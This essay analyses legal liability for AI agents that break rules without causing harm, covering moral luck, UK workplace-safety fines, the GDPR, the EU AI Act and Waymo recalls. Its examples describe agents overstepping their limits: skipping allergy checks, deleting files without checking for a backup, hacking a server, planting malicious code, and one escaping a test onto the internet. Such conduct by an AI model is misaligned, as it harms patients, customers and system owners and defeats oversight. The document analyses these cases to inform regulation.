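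Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that American lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or new federal laws against AI companies whose agents hack, and that existing law may offer no clear answer. A prosecutor would face the same problem over intention as the server's owner would in a civil claim, and courts tend to resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

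The legal position changes once someone learns of the access. Suppose an engineer sees the login in Monday's log but leaves the agent running, and it enters the server again on Tuesday. By then the engineer knows that such access is unauthorised. An English jury may infer intent if a person knew that a result was virtually certain, so it could infer that the engineer intended Tuesday's access if the agent uses the password on every job. If the agent does so on one job in ten, the engineer was probably only reckless. AISI's quick shutdown would make it very hard to argue that anyone there intended the attacks.

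One British endangerment offence covers more than the risk of bodily injury. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act punishes unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. An agent that got malicious code into widely used software might create such a risk, but its deployer would be guilty only if someone at the deployer knew what the agent was doing.

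### Strict liability for systemic risk

Krook proposes that the most serious cases be strict liability crimes, which require no intent or carelessness. These would apply to developers whose agents cause systemic risks, by which he means large-scale effects on whole societies, economies or infrastructures that can build up, spread and become irreversible. He thinks such risks are serious enough to count as wrongs against the state.

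His main comparison is with chemical manufacturing, where a company can be criminally liable for letting dangerous substances into a river even if it was not careless. Strict liability encourages companies to be vigilant and puts the risk on those who profit from it. It would also spare prosecutors from having to find a person who foresaw what the agent would do, which may be impossible when thousands of people contributed to an AI system.

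The proposal targets developers, so it would cover a laboratory that runs its own agent but not a hospital that bought one. Krook separately suggests strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, which could apply to an ordinary deployer. If everyone knew that a certain kind of agent tended to skip safety checks, the first hospital could no longer argue that it had no warning.

Krook raises two objections to his main proposal. First, people can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research on such attacks, so a developer might be unable to comply however hard it tried. Second, researchers are already trying to make the models safe, so the threat of punishment may add little.

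Systemic risk is also hard to define. An inspector can measure how much of a chemical is in a river, but nobody has a comparable measure for systemic risk, and a harm that builds up slowly may be recognisable only after it has happened. A developer could hardly know in advance whether a harmless violation would count. The malicious code in AISI's incident might count because other software could have spread it, but one maintainer was able to stop it, so it might not.

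Strict liability would also treat the first and third hospitals alike if it applied to them. Duff accepts that a person can endanger others without realising it, so a strict crime of endangerment makes sense as a concept. But he thinks that if criminal liability depends on fault, recklessness is its natural basis here, and Husak's requirement of high fault would rule out a strict offence. A fine for an unavoidable violation may be tolerable as a cost of doing business, as some workplace safety offences show, but when a court convicts a defendant of a crime, it also declares publicly that the defendant did something wrong. A defence of reasonable precautions would answer much of this objection, but it would turn Krook's crime into something close to a failure-to-prevent offence.

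## Whether a lucky outcome should reduce blame

Where endangering others is a crime, the penalty is usually far lower than for causing harm. In England, careless driving carries a fine, while causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison. As Duff points out in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the difference between the two offences may be pure luck.

Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* describes two people, Sally and John, who both drive home after drinking too much. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John gets home without incident. Philosophers have generally assumed that people blame Sally more. Yet it also seems that people are responsible only for what they control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would be in the road. This conflict is the problem of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous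 in the 1970s.

The same problem arises if two storage companies have no lock on deletions and their agents each delete a customer's data without checking for a backup. One company happens to have a backup, but the other doesn't, and its customer loses data worth $1 million.

### Whether results change what people deserve

The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth thinks results should not affect how much blame someone deserves. On this view, a careless driver who hits a pedestrian is no more to blame than an equally careless driver on an empty road, because neither controlled whether a pedestrian was there.

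Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would rebuild criminal law on the principle that luck in how an act turns out should not affect blame. Simons, reviewing their book in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, largely agrees with them on this point. Alexander and Ferzan would punish a driver who speeds round a blind bend and just misses another car as if he had killed everyone in it, and would punish him the same if the other lane was empty. In one of their examples, twenty people each fire a rifle at a victim, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which. It hardly seems to matter who fired the live round. They also ask why, if bad luck adds to blame, good luck does not reduce it when a reckless act happens to do some good.

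They would punish only people who were aware of the risk, so their system would be harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. Of the three hospitals whose agents skipped allergy checks, the one that had no warning would escape punishment even if a patient died. The manager who read the alerts and did nothing would face the same punishment whether or not anyone died.

Michael Moore, who thinks results matter, objects that the argument from control moves from "we are not responsible for what we do not control at all" to "we are not responsible for what we do not control completely", as Lamond explains in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*. Sally did not control where the child was, but she could have taken a taxi, and then the child would have lived. She can therefore be blamed for the death, while John can be blamed only for creating a risk.

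Andrew Simester accepts that much but denies that Sally is more blameworthy. In Lamond's summary, she is culpable for more without being more culpable, because how much she is to blame depends on how badly she weighed other people's interests when she decided to drive. The law could convict her of a more serious crime but should not punish her more on that ground. Lamond is not fully persuaded, because if Jane sends Keith flowers to cheer him up and succeeds, there seems to be more to praise than if she had only tried. Simester's view still fits the two storage companies well. The unlucky one has a loss to answer for, but their conduct before the deletion shows no difference in carelessness.

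Duff thinks harm can justify a heavier sentence, but only a modestly heavier one. When someone attacks a victim and misses, it is natural to ask whether the failure should reduce the penalty, but for careless endangerment Duff starts with the penalty for the risk alone and asks whether harm should increase it. A deployer whose violation caused no harm would then have no reduction to claim.

Duff keeps the increase small because a careless driver, unlike an attacker, never wanted the harm. A court should assume that the driver was distressed as soon as she saw what she had done, so the sentence only has to confirm a response she already has. He also insists that harm should increase the penalty only if it comes from the danger that made the conduct wrong. Driving without insurance is an offence, but the lack of insurance does not make a crash more likely, so a death should not increase the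 penalty for it. Likewise, if an agent breaks a rule about message format and a customer then loses files for an unrelated reason, the loss should not make the violation more serious.

Sarch (2022), in *Don't Be Cruel*, also defends lighter punishment for careless people who happen to cause no harm, but he assumes they are as culpable as those who do. He argues that a legislature that always punished carelessness as much as the offender deserved would be cruel, because nobody can be careful at every moment for years. It must therefore be lenient in some cases. It does better to choose those where nobody was hurt, because injured people usually have stronger and more urgent claims to see justice done. If it chose by tossing a coin, half of the injured victims would see the person who hurt them let off.

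This gives lucky wrongdoers reason to hope for leniency, but not to think they did less wrong. It also depends on how victims feel, and Sarch concedes that the evidence is mixed. In one large study, victims of attempted robbery suffered worse psychological effects than victims of completed robbery. The lucky storage company's customers will probably not complain, but that is partly because only the company has the log.

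### Lewis's penal lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis offers a different defence of punishing results. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort, but Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. Lewis rejects the usual reasons for punishing Dee more, including the idea that success shows greater determination. Success is some evidence of determination, he argues, but it is so unreliable that a court should look at better evidence.

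He then imagines a system that punishes both men by lottery. It changes in stages:

- A court convicts both men and makes each draw a straw. Someone who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
- An official draws the straws before the trial, and those who draw a long straw get a short prison sentence instead of going free.
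- The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime. If the stand-in victim dies, the criminal loses.
- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the real victim died, the criminal loses.

Lewis sees no important difference in justice between one stage and the next, and the last stage is existing law. On this account, Dee and Dum receive the same punishment, a risk equal to the one they imposed, but Dee loses. The court also doesn't have to measure the risk, because the crime itself sets the odds. That would be an advantage with the storage companies, where the 0.2% chance of loss is hard to prove.

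It is less clear that the lottery is fair. A defender can say that equally guilty people face the same odds, and that people already accept lotteries for burdens that are hard to divide. An opponent can answer that one man dies, the other does not, and the state chose a system that would produce this difference. Lewis thought the defender was winning the argument but still suspected the lottery was unjust, though he could not say why.

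The defence's weaknesses are easier to see with companies. A fine is easy to divide, so the state could charge both storage companies $2,000 for each skipped check instead of making one of them lose $1 million. It needs a lottery only if estimating the $2,000 is too hard or too expensive. Lewis's lottery also begins with a conviction for everyone, and even the winners serve some time. In negligence, the lucky company has no judgment against it, pays nothing and is never found to be at fault, so it is hard to call the punishment equal.

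The unfairness also depends on how often a company takes the risk. A company that skips 100 checks a year has no loss in about 82% of years, so luck largely decides what it pays. A company that skips 10,000 would expect 20 losses a year and, if the losses are independent, would have between 15 and 25 in about 78% of years, so what it pays would be close to a fixed charge for its carelessness. Luck is therefore a more serious problem for small deployers, and for harms so rare that even a large deployer may never cause one.

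### Blame, punishment and compensation

People who say that luck should make no difference may mean any of three things about the lucky storage company:

- It is as blameworthy as the unlucky one.
- It deserves the same punishment.
- It owes the same compensation.

The first claim is the easiest to accept, since the two companies took the same risk for the same reasons. The second follows only if nothing except blame may affect punishment. Sarch denies that, and courts already consider other factors, such as whether an offender hid evidence or showed remorse.

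The third claim does not follow from the first. Compensation makes up for a loss, and the lucky company's customer still has every file, so a payment of $1 million would be a gift. Lewis adds in a footnote that Dee violates both his victim's right not to be harmed and the right not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the second. Someone can therefore hold that Dee and Dum are equally wicked and still think that only Dee's victim has a claim for an injury.

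Blame and compensation also come apart in the other direction, since even a careful manufacturer can owe compensation under strict product liability.

This separation can leave people who cause harm with debts far out of proportion to their carelessness. In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagines two drivers who each glance at a shop window. Only one hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. The usual justification for making the driver pay is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the motorcyclist did nothing wrong. A state could instead pay accident victims from a public scheme, as New Zealand does. Insurance can also spread the cost. A storage company with 100 skips a year could replace the small chance of a ruinous debt with a premium somewhat higher than its expected loss of $200,000.

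So a legislature could, without contradicting itself, fine both storage companies the same amount for the missing lock and make only the unlucky one compensate a customer.

### Experiments on outcome bias

Even people who think results should not affect blame find it hard to ignore them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation with an 8% death rate. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had the same information about the risk. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful decision higher in 44% and the failed one higher in 9%. The researchers asked eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but still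 rated successful decisions higher.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one result. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

These decisions were reasonable gambles that broke no rules. Kneer and Machery's cases are more like skipping a check. A mother leaves her two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes, and he either drowns or is unharmed. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and does not test it, and three children either die or are unharmed. Some participants judged only one version of a case, while others rated both together. The table shows how much more harshly participants judged the unlucky person, in standard deviations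 (a measure of how widely the ratings varied).

| Judgement | Bath, one version | Bath, both versions | Toymaker, one version | Toymaker, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| How blameworthy the person was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| How much punishment was due | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.07 | 0.64 |

The effect shrank when people compared the two versions, though only slightly for the toymaker's blame. Among people who saw both versions, 87% assigned exactly equal blame in the bath case and 83% did in the toymaker case. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck largely disappears on reflection, at least for blame. That conclusion goes a little far, because a survey cannot show that the majority is right. But the results do weaken any argument that relies on everyone blaming Sally more.

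By contrast, only 64% chose equal punishment for the two mothers, and 55% for the two toymakers. Some of the others may have been biased, but some may have held a considered view like Duff's.

Another study, of 566 people, suggests how the bias works. Those who read that the child drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother knew or believed. But the first group was more likely to say she should have recognised a high risk, a judgment close to the legal test for negligence.

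### Reading a log after the result is known

An investigator who reads "check skipped, no loss reported" is likely to rate the risk lower than someone who reads about the same skip after a loss. Baron and Hershey's seven students showed that good intentions are not enough to prevent this. It would be better for a colleague to remove the result from the log first. The investigator would then write down how likely a loss was and what the deployer should have done before learning what happened. If the result is already public, the investigator can at least write out the opposite outcome and judge both together.

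People judging a decision should sometimes see its result, because the result can be evidence. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, or about the risk in similar cases. Suppose an investigator is unsure whether a skipped check has a 0.2% or a 2% chance of causing a loss. A loss is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so one loss is strong evidence for that rate. One skip without a loss is almost equally likely at either rate (99.8% and 98%), so it is hardly evidence for either. A run of 100 skips without a loss is about six times as likely at the lower rate. A deployer can reasonably cite a year without losses to argue that the risk was small, provided it looked for losses, but a single lucky escape gives that argument almost no support.

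### Whether the arguments apply to companies

These arguments are about people, and not all of them apply equally well to companies. The case for equal blame applies to a company at least as well as to a person, because a company's fault is often a lasting arrangement, such as a missing lock at a storage company, which an investigator can examine whether or not it caused harm. A driver's fault may be a momentary lapse that nobody can reconstruct.

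Sarch's case for leniency is weaker for companies. People make mistakes when they are tired, distracted or stressed, and no one can avoid this for years on end. A company can install an automatic lock, which tiredness and stress do not affect. But companies still depend on fallible staff, and no lock is perfect. The hospital whose tested agent began skipping checks after an update has a fair claim to some leniency, but a company that has seen 100 skipped checks in its own log does not.

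Duff's reason for keeping the increase modest also applies poorly to companies, since a company cannot feel distress when it learns that a customer has lost everything. A court could consider the company's later conduct instead, but Duff would not let a driver's later reactions affect her sentence. Without the assumption of distress, his argument does not clearly establish how much a company's fine should increase when harm occurs.

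A more basic doubt is whether a company can deserve anything. Sarch suggests that a legislature can have duties of its own, because it can reach positions that none of its members fully holds. A company's board can do the same, so perhaps a company can also be at fault in its own right. But its shareholders, staff and customers bear the cost of a fine, and most of them had no say in whether to install the lock. A legislature that takes this doubt seriously can still fine companies to make them more careful, but it would have to justify the size of the fine by its effects rather than by what the company deserves.

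## Regulatory duties that can be breached without injury

Legislatures already let authorities penalise companies for dangers that hurt nobody, mostly through regulatory offences. These are breaches of statutory duty that an authority can penalise, often without proof of intent or injury. British workplace safety law is a useful first example because judges have worked out in detail what counts as a risk and how large the fine should be.

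### A duty not to expose people to risk

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that people outside its workforce "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety", so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 2 creates a similar duty towards employees. Breaching either duty is a crime with no upper limit on the fine.

In a 1993 case against London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal decided what "risks" means. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The court upheld the conviction. According to Brightmine's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court held that a possibility of danger was enough, and that a narrower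 reading would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

This reading avoids much of the trouble Westen found in endangerment crimes. A section 3 charge would concern how the hospital ran its medicine orders, and any patient whose allergies nobody had checked faced a possibility of danger. The prosecutor would therefore not have to find the allergic patient among the hospital's 200 skipped checks. Because one charge can cover a long period, the prosecutor would also not have to choose between one offence and 200.

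*R v EGS Ltd* (2009) concerned a company that had fitted the electrical parts of the gates at a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy reached through a gap to press the exit button, and the opening gates crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case on a charge covering 20 months because he thought the prosecution had to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that EGS's conduct was connected to the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points. The prosecution had to prove only that EGS exposed people to a risk that was more than "trivial or fanciful". EGS could then defend itself by proving that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

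The judges were following *Chargot* (2008), in which Lord Hope explained that cases without an injury are harder to prosecute. After an accident at work, the facts alone are usually enough to indicate a breach. Without an accident, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. A deployer's log would provide much of this evidence, since it records which checks the agent skipped and when. A pharmacist would still have to explain to the court why a skipped check was dangerous.

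Of the three hospitals whose agents skipped these checks, the one that had no warning was safe from a charge of reckless endangerment, but under section 3 it would have to prove that a lock was not reasonably practicable. English courts ask whether the burden of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which is a stricter test than Learned Hand's formula. A lock that adds a minute to each order would probably count as reasonably practicable. The hospital's best argument would be that nobody could have foreseen that a well-tested agent would need a lock, since foreseeability can still matter to this defence.

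The prosecutor does not have to find a guilty director, because the duty belongs to the employer itself. In the 1990s, British Steel argued that its senior management had not been at fault, but it was still convicted. The prosecutor also does not need a theory of vicarious liability for AI agents, because an agent that releases medicine orders is part of how the hospital conducts its business.

But the Act protects only health and safety, so the storage company's customers could lose every file they own without a breach of section 3. In England, the Care Quality Commission normally takes over cases about unsafe treatment of patients, under separate regulations. Those regulations make it an offence to expose a patient to a significant risk of avoidable harm, so they don't require an injury either.

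### Working out a fine

Courts in England and Wales use the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015) to set fines for these offences. It took effect in February 2016 and is still in use. Pump Court Chambers' *Sentencing Guidelines for HSE Offences and public bodies* (2026) examines its adjustments for public bodies. Under the guideline, the offence "is in creating a risk of harm", so the court starts with the risk and may increase the fine if anyone was injured.

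Suppose the hospital whose manager ignored the alerts is a private hospital in England with a turnover of £30 million, and it is charged under section 3.

1. **Culpability.** Ignoring concerns and letting a breach continue for a long time are both examples of high culpability.
2. **Harm risked.** An allergic reaction can kill, which puts it at the most serious of three levels. The court must then choose a high, medium or low likelihood, and the guideline gives no percentages. A single skipped check had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing death or serious injury, so suppose the court chooses low. That gives harm category 3, where category 1 is the worst and category 4 the mildest.
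3. **Turnover.** For an organisation with a turnover between £10 million and £50 million, the starting point is £210,000.
4. **People exposed.** Because the breach exposed many patients, the court must consider moving up to category 2 or substantially up within category 3. Suppose it moves to category 2, where the starting point is £450,000 and the range is £220,000 to £1.2 million.
5. **Record and conduct.** The hospital has no previous convictions and reported the violations itself. Suppose the court reduces the fine to £400,000.
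6. **Money saved.** The court should normally add what the hospital saved by breaking the law. If a lock would have cost £20,000, the fine becomes £420,000.
7. **Guilty plea.** An early plea normally earns a reduction of one third, leaving £280,000.

The hospital could contest the fourth step by arguing that it endangered only the one patient with a relevant allergy. The Science Museum case weakens that argument, but a court might still accept it as a reason to stay in category 3.

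The table shows the starting points for all three hospitals, assuming that each has the same turnover and that pharmacists or nurses happened to prevent every injury.

| Hospital | Culpability | Category 3 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning of the skipped checks | Low | £14,000 | £40,000 |
| Manager ignored three alerts | High | £210,000 | £450,000 |
| Director switched off the lock | Very high | £400,000 | £800,000 |

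The agents behaved identically, but the starting fine for the director's hospital would be 20 to 29 times as high as for the hospital without a warning. Whether the breach happened to cause harm would make much less difference. If it had been a significant cause of a patient's death, the court would have to consider moving up one category, or substantially up within the same one. For the hospital with the ignored alerts, moving from category 3 to category 2 would roughly double the starting point. This is close to the modest increase that Duff recommends for careless endangerment, although a death could also lead to a separate charge of corporate manslaughter.

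### Prosecutions where nobody was hurt

Courts impose large fines in such cases. In November 2022, a steel tower at the Fawley oil refinery partly collapsed and ruptured pipes, releasing about 2,400 kg of highly flammable gas over 33 hours. Workers were nearby, but no injuries were reported. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that Esso had identified the corrosion as early as 2010 but had not taken appropriate action. HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* reports that the company pleaded guilty under section 3 and was fined in June 2026.

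The prosecution of the property developer Nofax Enterprises is closer to the case of skipped checks in a log than the Fawley leak is, because it began with inspections rather than a visible emergency. HSE visited the company's building site in London four times in 13 months and found unsafe work at height, poor fire precautions and silica dust. It issued nine enforcement notices, but the risks continued. HSE's *Property developer fined for multiple construction site failures* mentions no injury and reports a fine of £63,000 in March 2025. An HSE inspector said the regulator "will not wait until workers are seriously injured, or worse".

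Around the same time, a court fined an indoor skiing company £100,000 after a 12-year-old boy died on its slope. Esso's fine was ten times as large, though nobody was hurt at Fawley. Esso's larger turnover probably explains much of the difference.

Most deployers whose violations cause no harm would never reach a court, however. Five other prosecutions that HSE announced in early 2025 all followed a death or serious injury. Five cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, but accidents dominate because they alert inspectors, whereas someone has to go looking for a harmless breach.

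### "Serious" violations in American workplaces

American federal law also penalises workplace dangers before an accident, but it applies a different test. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a violation is "serious" if there is a substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result. Courts have generally taken this to mean that serious injury would be likely if an accident happened, even if the accident itself is unlikely.

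Suppose a warehouse's agent restarts a conveyor belt without confirming that the repair worker has left, and the worker happens to be on a break. This could be a serious violation even if such accidents are rare, because a moving belt can sever an arm. The likelihood of an accident would mainly affect the size of the penalty. In the English guideline, likelihood and severity together determine the harm category.

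The American employer has a defence that the English one lacks. A violation is not serious if the employer did not know of it and could not have known with reasonable diligence. The penalties are also far smaller, at no more than $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025 and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The Act protects only employees, so it would not cover the hospital's patients.

### Fines and compensation under the GDPR

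The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to the storage company if the files contain information about identifiable people. Article 32 requires appropriate security, including protection against accidental loss and the ability to restore data after an incident. An agent that deletes personal files without checking for a backup could put the company in breach even if no data is lost.

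Two articles of the GDPR then lead to different results:

- Under Article 82, people can claim compensation if they have suffered material or non-material damage because of a breach.
- Under Article 83, an authority can impose a fine without showing that anyone suffered damage. For poor security, the limit is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of the basic principles carry double those limits.

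The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, May 2023) that a breach alone gives no right to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and that the breach caused it. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. It linked one man to a party he disliked, though it did not share the guess with anyone else. He was offended and claimed €1,000. The court contrasted compensation with fines, which serve to punish and do not depend on individual damage.

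The ruling partly favored claimants, because the court also rejected any requirement that the damage be serious. In a later case about hacked tax records, it accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. That would rarely help the storage company's customers, because they learn about a skipped check at the same time as they learn that their files are safe.

Fines do require fault. In December 2023, the same court ruled on a fine of about €14.5 million against Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company accused of keeping tenants' data for longer than necessary. The court held that an authority must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, but does not have to prove that managers knew about it or identify the employee responsible. The storage company would have difficulty denying negligence, because its own log records 100 skipped checks. Damage can still affect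 the size of a fine, since authorities must consider how many people a breach affected and how much damage they suffered.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act is the EU's main law written specifically for AI. Article 26 sets out a deployer's duties, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The main ones are:

- to use the system according to the provider's instructions (the "provider" is roughly the developer)
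- to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls it
- to monitor the system, and to stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- to inform workers before using the system at work, and to inform people when it helps to make certain decisions about them

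Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The provider's instructions require a person to review each rejection, but the company lets the agent send 300 rejections without review. All 300 applicants turn out to have been unqualified, so nobody missed out on a job. The company would still have breached Article 26.

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for such a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, are for practices the Act bans. As under the GDPR, an authority considers damage when it sets the amount but does not need to prove any.

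However, no authority can yet fine a deployer for breaching Article 26. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The hospital's agent might count as a medical device, and would then probably fall under the later date. The bans are already in force, as are some duties to disclose AI-generated content.

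Many agents will remain outside Article 26 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that deletes customers' files at the storage company probably would not be high-risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory whose agent escaped from a simulated exercise could therefore argue that it had no duties under the Act at the time. An authority might answer that the test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet.

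The Act therefore places few duties on deployers relative to how much they control. Article 26 regulates their choice of permissions and guardrails mostly by requiring them to follow the provider's instructions, but a provider cannot foresee every tool a deployer may connect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents in real settings. They also think agents widen the gaps between what the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each know.

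*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes that responsibility move from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous, because users then have less control. It also notes that companies further down the chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they lack bargaining power over contracts. The brief mainly addresses liability for harm, but its reasoning could also apply to violations that cause no harm.

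The right view depends on what caused the violation. The storage company chose to let its agent delete files without a lock, and a more autonomous model would make that choice worse. The hospital whose agent began skipping checks after an update had much less control over the cause. The Act can treat some deployers as providers, such as those that substantially modify a high-risk system or put an ordinary system to a high-risk use. But a deployer that only gives an ordinary agent dangerous permissions may remain outside both sets of duties.

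### American state laws

American states have passed many AI laws, but few create a general duty for deployers to run agents safely. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to the European approach. As enacted, it required deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and to assess the system's impact. The state's attorney general could enforce these duties without an injured claimant. But the legislature postponed the act before it took effect, and the act addressed discrimination rather than skipped safety checks.

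A Texas law in force since January 2026 covers both developers and deployers. It prohibits, among other things, deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to commit crimes. The intent requirement excludes nearly all the violations discussed here, because deployers seldom want their agents to break rules. Illinois requires employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. An employer can breach that duty without harming an applicant, but the breach would be the failure to give notice, not anything the agent did.

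Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. A developer that fails to follow its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, even if no catastrophe occurs. However, the law gives developers considerable freedom over what to promise, and a hospital or storage company that only uses someone else's model has no duties under it.

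### Driverless cars

Among autonomous systems, driverless cars have given regulators the most experience with harmless violations. Traffic rules are fairly precise, and the cars break them in public. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

California had already passed a law to close this gap, and it took effect in July 2026. A police officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the car. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. A U-turn that hurt nobody can therefore go on the record the department uses to judge the whole fleet.

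An ordinary traffic ticket is less suited to a company that operates self-driving cars than to a human driver. A fine of a few hundred dollars may influence a person, but a large company could treat it as a minor operating cost. Thousands of cars running the same software may also repeat the same mistake, whereas one person's mistake is weak evidence of how other people drive.

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In one, the district said, a child had just crossed in front of the car.

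None of these incidents had caused a reported injury when Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. American law requires a recall when a vehicle defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no one has been injured. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the Austin district then reported further violations. A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

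Waymo defended its overall record by pointing out that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. That record is a good reason to keep the fleet as a whole on the road, since passengers might otherwise switch to more dangerous drivers, but it does little to justify tolerating a specific fault that the company can fix. The regulator's response was reasonable because it concentrated on correcting the fault, though it did less to ensure that the correction would work.

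Waymo is both developer and deployer, so California did not have to divide responsibility between those roles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with cars that have a human occupant. As Interface describes it, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. This rule is less suitable for the storage company because, unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, the company can design the agent's access and add a lock.

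### Paperwork, trivial breaches and outdated rules

Critics of these duties fear that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer. A deployer could appoint a human overseer, train her and file the certificate, then give her 5,000 decisions a day to review. This is a weakness of Article 26, since several of its duties concern procedures. But Article 26 also requires deployers to give the overseer the necessary support, and a regulator could inspect what she actually does.

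Section 3 is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because it requires the employer to prevent exposure to risk. The Sentencing Council's guideline gives a system that staff do not follow properly as an example of medium culpability. For the £30 million hospital in category 3, the starting point for the fine would be £100,000. A good written policy would therefore be better than none, but it would not excuse the hospital if the agent did not follow it.

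Existing laws have several ways to avoid punishing breaches that hardly matter, which for an AI agent might be writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Section 3 does not cover trivial or fanciful risks. In *Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal overturned a headmaster's conviction after a young pupil fell from a playground step and later died, because it found no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. American workplace inspectors can issue a notice without a penalty for violations that have no direct or immediate relationship to safety or health. Under the GDPR, authorities can reprimand a company for a minor breach instead of fining it.

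These filters work best when the duty concerns risk. They are weaker for a duty to keep a log or give a notice, because the authority may find a clear breach without knowing how dangerous it was. Legislators could require authorities to consider what the missing log or notice was meant to prevent before they choose a penalty.

The hardest objection to answer is that technology moves faster than legislation. The EU wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues think it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks after deployment. Agents that plan their own steps and use new tools fit that assumption badly. By the time the postponed duties apply, agents may have changed again.

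A broad duty stays applicable longer as technology changes. Parliament passed section 3 in 1974, and prosecutors could apply it to a hospital's AI agent without amendment. A broad duty also prevents companies from relying too heavily on common practice. In the case of the crushed boy, a witness from the gate industry said exit buttons were commonly placed where EGS had put its button, but the Court of Appeal still left the question of risk to the jury. AISI's point that its test settings were common would not settle the question under such a duty either.

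Under a broad duty, a deployer may not know what it must do until a court decides that it did too little. British safety law reduces this uncertainty with approved codes of practice, which a regulator can update without a new Act. Failing to follow a code is not an offence in itself, but in a prosecution the employer must then show that it complied with the law in some other way. For example, if a code for medicine agents recommended an automatic lock, a hospital that instead had a pharmacist check every order by hand could still prove that its patients were just as safe.

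## Suits by public authorities over agents that escaped control

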